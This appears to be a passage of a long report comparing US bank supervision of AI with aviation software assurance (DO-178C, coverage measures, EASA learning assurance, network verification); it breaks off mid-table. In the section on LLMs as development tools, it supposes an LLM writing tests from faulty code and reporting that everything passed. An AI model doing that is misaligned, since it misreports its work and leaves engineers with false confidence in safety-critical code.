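For the next few months, national banks had no federal text specifically on supervising generative AI. In *Preparing for AI Governance Examinations*, Cain noted that the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which supervisors agree on common examination methods, had not issued an AI booklet. Cain advised banks to prepare for examiners who would apply existing expectations to AI. An examiner looking at cybersecurity or an outside supplier could ask about an LLM during a routine examination without first deciding whether the LLM counted as a model.

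*Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, suggests what such questions could involve. It asks whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and employees' personal accounts, and whether the bank can show that staff are not entering confidential client information. It argues that a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction, and that governance requires evidence that people follow it. These are reasonable questions about control, but a bank could answer them all well and still not know how often its approved summariser is wrong.

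State supervisors acted before the federal agencies did. In September 2026 their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use when they inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Most of these banks are small, so the playbook covers many that are well below the $30 billion threshold in the April guidance.

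Sanneh (2026), in *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks*, reported on September 28 that Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, was limiting how many days examiners could spend at the banks they oversee. An examiner can quickly confirm that a bank has an AI inventory, but needs longer to check whether the bank's tests would detect a 2 per cent error rate.

The agencies also promised in April to ask banks and the public for information on model risk management, particularly for generative and agentic AI. The OCC said the request would come "in the near future". It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it.

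### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, with a framework for examining how banks use AI in areas such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The title comes from an executive order that replaced the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The OCC defines SI as the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It does not use the term to mean a system more capable than people.

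That definition is broad enough to include a machine-learning credit score. The OCC therefore refers readers to the April guidance for AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and says the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The OCC also discloses that it used SI to help prepare the framework, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars. Two of the components, human oversight and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each.

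| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is unfit for purpose | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human oversight; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and answers for it | Governance and accountability; human oversight; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
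| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; suppliers; internal audit and independent challenge |

The purpose component comes closest to the written specification that older assurance rules begin with. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person should step in. For a payment agent, this could include the accounts it may pay and the largest amount it may send. A bank can enforce both limits in ordinary software outside the LLM, where conventional testing works well.

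Model risk management is one of sixteen components, and the OCC considers its principles useful but does not apply them in full. According to Morrison Foerster, they may be instructive for development, validation and monitoring, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The relevant factors include the possible consequences, how fast the system changes, whether its answers vary and whether it relies on a supplier's continuously updated model. Frequency is the easiest to adapt sensibly, because an annual validation is little evidence about a model that the supplier changed last week. Independence is harder to adapt well, because although the OCC says that uses with higher consequences may warrant more independent validation, a bank in a hurry could read "adapted" as permission for less.

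The monitoring component covers average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm, which average scores can hide. A summariser that is right 98 per cent of the time may score well even if the other 2 per cent of its summaries leave out criminal convictions. The resilience component extends to outside agents that deal with the bank, such as one a customer uses to move money between accounts. A bank cannot validate its customers' agents, so it has to limit what they can do through its own channels.

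### Tiering by consequence

The April guidance separates systems partly by the technology they use. In November the OCC told examiners that banks may classify uses of AI by their potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much authority to act the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The rules-based agent would probably not count as a model under the April guidance.

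Morrison Foerster lists other factors that a bank may weigh:

- whether the bank can reverse the decision
- the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- the sensitivity of the data
- how well anyone can explain the result
- the permissions the system holds
- which other systems depend on it

The same LLM can therefore belong in different tiers. If a compliance officer reads its summary, opens the articles behind it and decides what to do, the LLM has little authority and the officer has a chance to catch a mistake. If the bank then lets the system make that decision by closing alerts automatically whenever the summary finds nothing serious, an omitted conviction could mean that no one ever looks at the customer. Similarly, a payment agent limited to refunds of $50 to a customer's original card is much easier to tolerate than one that can send large transfers abroad, which the bank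 may never recover.

This is a better basis for deciding how much to check than whether an output is a number, but it depends on the bank describing its own arrangements accurately. The OCC distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a "human on the loop", who watches and can intervene in practice. If either person provides little actual oversight, the bank will put the system in too low a tier, and the evidence on human oversight gives some reason to worry about this. The OCC calls its tiering method and tier definitions illustrative, so a bank can also keep its own scale.

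The framework sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it even to assess their own systems. Examiners are not to treat super intelligence (SI) as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to state how much SI risk they are willing to take. Most of the suggestions use "may" or "could". Banks could formally ignore the document, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that they typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks that know what their examiners have read will probably prepare answers.

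### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors define the scope of their rules differently. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its definition of a model allows outputs to be qualitative as well as quantitative, so an LLM summariser fits the definition whether or not a paragraph counts as an estimate. The regulator also wants banks to consider applying the relevant parts of model risk management to fixed rules that are complex and materially affect business decisions, even if those rules do not count as models.

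In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of Guideline E-23, which takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers insurers as well as banks. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods, and the guideline has no exception for generative AI.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and took comments until January 31, 2026. The draft covers generative AI and agents at all financial institutions, with a 12-month transition after the authority issues the final text. Institutions would rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Reliance is close to what the OCC later called transfer of agency.

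A wide definition of a model can still leave out parts of an AI system. Under the British approach, the LLM inside a payment agent is a model, but the agent's permission to send money belongs to the surrounding software. A validator could test the LLM thoroughly and never ask why it has access to the payments system. The Singaporean draft and the OCC framework both look at the use as a whole, so a review under either is more likely to cover that access. Bringing a system under the rules also does not provide the missing tests. A British bank that validates a news summariser has as much trouble measuring how often it is wrong as an American bank that does so voluntarily.

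### Restraint or a gap

Defenders of the American exclusion can argue that without it, supervisors would have had to write detailed rules for a technology that changes faster than they can revise the rules. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) describes this as the regulators' own position but insists that banks still have to face the risks. In April the OCC (2026) presented the revised guidance as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had made a related case for lighter treatment of low-risk AI.

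Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners can manage without new rules because they already have tools for checking that banks' AI systems operate safely. The exclusion also spares banks from running tests that do not fit, such as back-testing a summary, which makes no predictions.

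Critics see a gap in coverage for the most capable systems, which are also the ones banks have the least experience with. Some are more concerned with supervisors' powers than with the footnote. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, she warned that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

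In *9 seconds*, the newsletter writer mhsu2112 expects accidents involving agents to become more frequent and more severe as banks and other companies build their operations around agents. The article proposes that banks manage outside suppliers according to how autonomous their agents are, regardless of how the suppliers are labelled. It also calls for independent reporting of AI accidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The OCC's tiering is close to the first proposal. The framework also mentions internal incident reports and existing legal duties to notify, but these fall far short of the second proposal because they don't provide for an independent investigator who publishes what went wrong.

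Rapid change in generative AI is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to exclude it from general principles, since SR 11-7 prescribed few tests anyway. GAO and the Wells Fargo researchers had already treated those principles as usable for AI. The agencies could have kept effective challenge for LLMs without prescribing a method.

The exclusion's practical effect is less clear, because the April guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. To criticise a bank for a badly validated model, whether a credit score or an LLM, an examiner has to show a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The exclusion may do more to weaken validators inside the bank. Before April, a validator who wanted to delay a risky summariser could at least argue that SR 11-7 required an independent review. Now the validator has to rely on the bank's own policy, which the bank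 can change, and on a framework that the OCC wrote for its examiners and does not expect banks to use.

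## Tracing avionics code to requirements and measuring test coverage

US bank supervisors let each bank decide how much evidence about a model is enough. Aircraft software developers have less freedom. DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) leaves most of the methods to them, but it lists the objectives they must meet and the records they must keep. For all but the least critical software, they must trace the code to requirements and measure how much of it their tests exercise. Both tasks are demanding but feasible for code that people wrote, whereas they are almost meaningless for a neural network.

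### Software levels

The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which reflects the worst effect of a failure.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, or serious or fatal injuries to passengers | 69 | 18 |
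| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

A check is independent when the person who verifies an item did not write it. Levels A and B have almost the same objectives, but Level A requires 12 more independent checks.

The largest increase in objectives is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36. At Level D, developers test the software against its high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, they also test it against detailed, low-level requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design at Level D. Developers therefore face the fewest obstacles to using a neural network at that level.

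### From requirement to code

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A system requirement might be that it must never deploy in flight. Software engineers could turn this into a high-level requirement that the reverser deploy only if the pilot has selected it and a sensor on the left or right landing gear detects the aircraft's weight. They then write low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from. A programmer writes the code, and testers write tests from the requirements. The engineers record links between requirements, code and tests, so a reviewer can start from a requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement it implements.

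Code with no such explanation is a problem even if it has never caused a fault. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which covers the previous edition of the standard, explains that tests written from requirements can show that the software does what it should, but not that it does nothing else. If a programmer left in a debugging routine that deploys the reverser, every test could pass without calling it.

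Testers therefore run the requirements-based tests and measure how much of the code they exercise, which is called structural coverage. If some code did not run, someone has to find out why. If a test or a requirement is missing, the team adds it, and if the code has no purpose, the team removes it. Writing a test from the code just to make the line run does not count because, as Hayhurst and colleagues point out, someone who works from the code tends to treat whatever it does as the expected result.

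### Modified condition/decision coverage

The required coverage rises with the software level. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

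The reverser's rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A means the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B means the left gear detects weight, and C means the right gear does. Four tests are enough for MC/DC. The last column shows what the code would do if the programmer had misplaced the brackets.

| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) | (A and B) or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | true |
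| 2 | false | true | false | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes, so A independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions the difference is small, four tests instead of eight. But Hayhurst and colleagues cite a survey of code from five airborne systems that found two decisions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years. The minimum for MC/DC is 37 tests, which would take less than half a second.

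Achieving full MC/DC falls far short of proving that code is correct. In the table, the code with misplaced brackets passes all four tests, which also achieve full MC/DC on it. Yet that code would deploy the reverser whenever the right gear's sensor reported weight, even if the pilot had not selected it, so a faulty sensor could trigger it in flight. A tester working from the requirement would probably catch this by checking that the reverser stays shut when the pilot has not selected it, whatever the sensor readings. Coverage is useful for checking tests that are already based on requirements.

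### The same measure on a neural network

One common kind of neural-network layer takes only a few lines of code:

```
for each neuron:
    x = bias
    for each input:
        x = x + weight * input
    output = max(0, x)
```

The weights and biases are numbers set during training. The only conditional step in the calculation is the last line, which outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise.

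Suppose a layer has one neuron with two inputs, weights of 3 and −2, and a bias of zero. The input (1, 0) makes x equal to 3, so the output is 3. The input (0, 1) makes x equal to −2, so the output is 0. These two tests run every statement and take both branches. They also achieve MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition.

If the weights are swapped, the input (1, 0) gives 0 and (0, 1) gives 3. The neuron now does the opposite of what it did before, but coverage is still 100 per cent. Almost any other weights would also give full coverage with two suitable inputs, apart from trivial exceptions such as all zeros. The branches are the same in each case because the weights determine the neuron's behaviour.

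A test that compared the output with a requirement would catch the swap, but the developer loses a reason to believe that the tests were thorough. When tests fully cover conventional code, an untested input will at least run through statements and decisions that some test has checked. In a network, every input runs through the same loop, so coverage doesn't show which inputs still need testing.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), researchers found that ten random inputs were enough to run every line of the Python code in each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering systems and malware detectors. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that want to certify such systems.

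Traceability fails in a similar way. A developer can write a low-level requirement to "compute the weighted sum and replace negative results with zero" and trace the loop to it, so a reviewer would find no unexplained code. But a requirement such as "recognise a runway from three miles away" depends on thousands or millions of weights together and does not correspond to any particular one. If a reviewer asks why one weight is 0.017, the developer can only answer that the training algorithm arrived at that number while reducing the network's errors.

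DO-178C has a category for data files that change what software does without changing its code, such as the timetable an operating system uses to run its tasks. The developer has to verify such a file together with the code, or test the code across all the values the file could hold. The developer could argue that the weights belong in this category. However, an engineer can explain each entry in a timetable and check it against the task it serves, and classifying the weights as data doesn't provide a way to do the same for each weight.

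### Measuring neurons instead

*DeepXplore* proposed a replacement called neuron coverage. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with output above t in at least one test / all neurons

At a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs that had run all the code covered at most 34 per cent of the neurons in any network. The measure also seemed to reflect differences in what a network was doing. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for images of different digits.

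The researchers' tool found thousands of errors, but this was weak evidence for neuron coverage because the tool also searched directly for inputs on which similar networks disagreed. When the researchers added neuron coverage as a goal, the tool found fewer disagreements in all three comparisons (776 instead of 871 in one), but the inputs were more varied. They considered this result better overall because many disagreements can have the same cause. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage in such work more likely came from the deliberate search for errors.

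Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the link between neuron coverage and finding defects more directly. They generated 2,095 test suites for eight image networks and deliberately increased neuron coverage. Coverage correlated strongly and positively with finding defects in only 2 of 64 results, and negatively in 33. Increasing it also tended to make the test images less natural. The defects were adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool a network, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary failures such as misreading a runway in fog. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also found several coverage measures to be poor indicators of how many faults a set of tests reveals.

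Coverage-driven testing still had some use. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found it less effective than gradient-based methods, which use the network's own mathematics to find errors. But retraining the network with those methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had uncovered, so the two approaches may find different weaknesses.

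Researchers also tried more elaborate measures, including an analogue of MC/DC in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022). NLC, a leading newer measure, captures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding tests can lower the NLC score. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's inventors proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

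Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended this research to language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. They made small changes to texts that the models had classified correctly. In one example, misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed a model's verdict on whether two questions meant the same thing, while misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not. On average, the coverage increases from changes that caused errors and from harmless changes differed by about 0.3 percentage points. If coverage revealed errors, the changes that caused them should have raised it far more. Coverage was better at tracking how varied the texts were, and did so in 26 of 33 configurations.

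These models are much smaller and older than the leading LLMs of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to them. The method would also be hard to use on a supplier-hosted LLM, because the customer usually cannot see its neurons.

It may be unfair to judge neuron coverage by how well it predicts faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that conventional code coverage may not predict them well either, and DO-178C mainly uses code coverage to find gaps in the tests and code without a requirement. Neuron coverage is even worse at this than at predicting faults. An engineer can investigate an unexercised line of code and perhaps remove it, but an inactive neuron gives them nothing similar to act on because no requirement defines its purpose.

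### The 2021 gap analysis

SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its review of existing standards, the 2021 document from SAE International with the number AIR6988 (ER-022 in Europe), covered hardware and whole systems as well as software, and equipment on the ground as well as in the air. Tracing a learned design to requirements was only one of its concerns. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the others:

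- Gaps in the training data can become gaps in behaviour. A network that saw few snow-covered runways might miss one, even though its code has no mistake in it.
- Developers find it harder to predict unexpected behaviour and to detect it with the usual checks.
- Designers and pilots may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
- A network's performance figures are probabilities, and the conventional systems around it have to allow for that uncertainty.

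According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. But DO-178C is still a good way to look for errors in the loop that runs a network, and such an error could bring down an aircraft. The committee therefore left the existing standards in place, and its own draft standard deals with the learned part.

The analysis covers machine learning in general and predates the widespread use of LLMs. Most of its concerns apply more strongly to LLMs because their input is open-ended and their answers vary.

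### Language models as development tools

Aviation developers mostly use LLMs on the ground, as tools that draft requirements, code or tests. This avoids much of the difficulty, because if an LLM writes the reverser's code, the aircraft carries only that code, which has ordinary branches that a reviewer can read, trace and measure with MC/DC. The main question is then whether the developer relies on the LLM being right.

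Under a DO-178C rule that long predates LLMs, a developer must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires, unless someone verifies the tool's output in the way the standard would otherwise require. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it can be trusted for that use. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what qualification involves at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The table follows the levels in the FAA's circular and assumes that no one verifies the output.

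| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces code that goes into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and its results also justify cutting other checks or development work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, with no further work cut | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The first row is stricter because a tool that writes code can put an error into the aircraft's software, while a tool that checks code can only fail to detect one.

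An LLM would be very hard to qualify at the upper levels, because they call for requirements and development records for the tool itself. Its weights can't be traced to requirements, just as those of an onboard neural network can't. TQL-5 is more plausible, since the developer mainly has to show that the tool does its stated job. That might be possible for a fixed copy of an LLM with a narrow task. But the FAA also expects an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its environment changes, and a developer can't do one for an update that the supplier hasn't announced.

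The practical course is to verify the output. A developer can have an LLM draft the reverser's code, then put it through the same reviews, requirements-based tests and coverage analysis as a colleague's work. The LLM then needs no qualification, however unreliable it is. This can save drafting time, but the developer must still do all the verification, which is a large part of the cost at Level A.

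The developer could lose much of this protection by letting the LLM write the tests as well. If asked for full MC/DC on the version with misplaced brackets, an LLM could produce the four tests in the table above, take the expected results from the code, and report that everything passed. Hayhurst and colleagues warned in 2001 against writing tests from code in this way. Even if the LLM works from the requirement, it may misread it the same way in both the code and the test. A person who carefully checks the tests against the requirement might catch this.

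Another approach is to have conventional software do some of the checking. *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which LLMs received plain-English requirements and the matching C code from a set of Lockheed Martin benchmark problems. The LLMs turned the requirements into assertions, which are statements in the code that must always hold. A separate verification program called ESBMC then checked whether the code could violate them, so the LLMs never decided whether the code was correct. However, ESBMC can only check the assertions it receives. If an LLM mistranslates a requirement, ESBMC may verify the wrong thing, so a person still has to compare each assertion with its requirement. The developer might also have to qualify ESBMC, but that is a more familiar job because ESBMC follows explicit rules that people designed.

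Coding standards allow more of the checking to be automated. DO-178C requires developers to define and follow one, and a conventional program can check many of the usual rules, such as those in MISRA C++. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) argues that LLM-generated code needs careful analysis against these rules in safety-critical work. Code that follows all of them can still behave incorrectly, for example by deploying the reverser at the wrong moment.

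### The case for DO-178C

The strongest evidence for the standard is that, up to 2012, no fatal airliner accident had been attributed to software errors. The later 737 MAX crashes came from faulty requirements rather than coding errors. No other industry that depends so heavily on software has an obviously better record.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to DO-178C. Airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, and nobody has flown a comparable fleet without the standard. The cost is easier to observe. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, reported that many developers in an industry survey thought MC/DC was difficult to achieve and exorbitantly expensive.

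Defenders of these objectives have a reasonable answer to concerns about cost. Hayhurst and colleagues observed that nobody had found an objective way to measure software quality by testing, and that the statistical methods that work for physical parts do not work for software. Regulators set failure-probability targets for aircraft systems, but DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software that meets its objectives. Without such a measure, the next best thing is to make developers explain every part of the code and show that they tested it. From this point of view, a neural network's failure to meet the objectives is useful to the regulator as a sign that the usual reasons for confidence are missing, and a waiver would not supply them.

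The standard has also accommodated new techniques before. Its 2011 revision came with supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The FAA allows developers to use these supplements only together with the main standard, so they did not displace the old objectives. But all three techniques still produce a design that people can read, so they are an imperfect precedent for machine learning.

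The weakness of this defence is that keeping learned software out of aircraft also has drawbacks. Bezzecchi and colleagues want to use it for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. A helicopter crew searching for survivors in fog might be safer with an imperfect detector than with none. DO-178C does not rule such a detector out, because the FAA and EASA already let applicants propose another way to comply. The applicant would need other evidence as convincing as a trace from requirement to code.

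## New assurance methods for machine learning in aircraft

EASA proposes learning assurance as a substitute for line-by-line traceability. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs it has not seen before. The evidence therefore concerns data, training and test results, and developers do not have to explain individual weights. The paper is guidance rather than law, but applicants can already use it to prepare for approval.

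Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code and up the other from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Conventional rules still apply to the system around the neural network and to the code that runs it.

### From operating conditions to final tests

The table follows a hypothetical camera system that helps a pilot find the runway.

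| Step | What the developer produces | A failure it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work | A list of parameters and their ranges | Nobody has decided whether the system should handle snow |
| Write requirements for the data | Rules on sources, accuracy, labelling and independence | Labellers disagree about where a runway ends |
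| Check the data against them | An analysis of completeness and representativeness | The data include almost no images taken at dusk |
| Train the network | A description of the network, its settings and its training results | Nobody can reproduce the network that passed the tests |
| Show that it generalises | Error bounds and results on separate test data | The network has memorised the airports in its training data |
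| Implement it | A record of each conversion and its effect | Rounding the weights makes distant runways disappear |
| Verify it against the original requirements | Test results from the aircraft's own hardware | The network fails with the camera actually fitted |

All the later evidence depends on the operational design domain. For the runway detector, this domain would include distance, visibility, time of day and camera properties such as blur from vibration. EASA allows the domain to be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies, but the system then has to detect when it has left the domain. Experts review the ranges of these parameters. If none of them thinks of wildfire smoke, the training data and the tests will probably both leave it out.

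The data requirements restore a kind of traceability. Reviewers can't trace a weight to a requirement, but they can ask where an image came from, who labelled it and how the developer altered it. EASA wants three separate sets of data. The developer trains the network on the first, compares versions of it on the second and keeps the third for the final tests. If the developer changes the network because of a poor final result, the third set may no longer be a fair test, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

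To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. Five parameters with ten ranges each would give 100,000 cells. For its final check, EASA asks for performance results covering every pair of parameters, which here means only 1,000 combinations. A fault that appears only when low sun, a wet runway and a vibrating camera occur together could go undetected. Images also vary in ways that no list of parameters captures, such as the scenery behind the runway. EASA concludes that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. Its *MLEAP final deliverable*, from a two-year research project on these problems, proposes a grid for choosing among methods.

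Training records let someone else repeat the training process, though they don't show that the network is safe. EASA also requires the developer to confirm that the network cannot keep learning in service.

Next, the developer has to limit the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation. One classical bound, which EASA gives as an example, is

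gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that type of model is. Suppose d is 13,000, which would be low for a modern network, and δ is 5 per cent. With a million examples, the gap could still be as large as 26 percentage points. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that for large networks such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

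The developer can instead test the finished network on new cases. Under a standard statistical bound, about 18,400 independent cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, regardless of the network's size. The estimate holds only if those cases resemble the flights on which the aircraft will use the system, and one percentage point is a wide margin in aviation.

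Implementation can introduce new errors because the network installed in the aircraft is rarely identical to the trained one. Developers convert the trained network to another format and may round its weights to save memory. EASA asks them to rerun the same test data on the converted network and explain any difference in the results. EASA also says that graphics processors, which often run neural networks, need guidance that does not exist yet.

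In the last step, developers test the installed network against its original requirements, including with unusual inputs and inputs from outside its domain. They then check that the tests covered every requirement. These tests provide good evidence of how often the network works in the listed conditions, but they don't show why it works, which a reviewer could learn from conventional code. EASA warns that some of its objectives may not be achievable with current technology.

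### Standards and rules still in draft

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing similar steps into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from August 1 to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE said that an earlier SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments and that they were then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31. It expected the supporting information and worked use cases in mid-2027.

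The draft covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards. It excludes software at Levels A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA sets the same limit for aircraft, but the draft goes one level further than EASA for air traffic systems on the ground. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports. A network could therefore meet the standard and still be open to attack, or mislead a pilot who trusts it too much.

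EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. On November 10, 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

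Until the rules are final, aviation companies have reason to start with AI that only assists people. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes advice to training organisations to start this way in the short term, building trust and competence while they wait for EASA to create a way to approve more autonomous systems.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap calls for starting with fixed networks in low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. It replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is only Level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA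 and Collins then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The agreement shows that the current regulatory system can accommodate a neural network, though it is a weak precedent for anything that controls the aircraft.

The FAA also thinks that ED-324 concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network itself. It would rather see measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. The criticism is fair because a careful process can still produce a poor network. But tests can't reveal a condition missing from the test data, so a regulator needs records of the process too.

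### Proving properties of a collision-avoidance network

For some small networks, developers can go beyond testing and prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. The best-known example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The original looks up its advice in tables that take up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for avionics hardware. Researchers at Stanford University trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less than three megabytes.

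The advice depends on seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and both aircraft's speeds. The researchers used five values for the previous advice and nine for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, for a total of 300, and about 13,300 weights and biases.

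In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for checking neural networks in which each neuron outputs either zero or its input. For any given combination of neurons at zero, the network's calculation is linear and easy to check, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all by calculating limits on each neuron's value and splitting the problem into cases only when necessary.

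The program searches for an input that breaks a rule. If it shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in the range, including those no tester would try. The researchers checked ten rules, five of which appear here in simplified form.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
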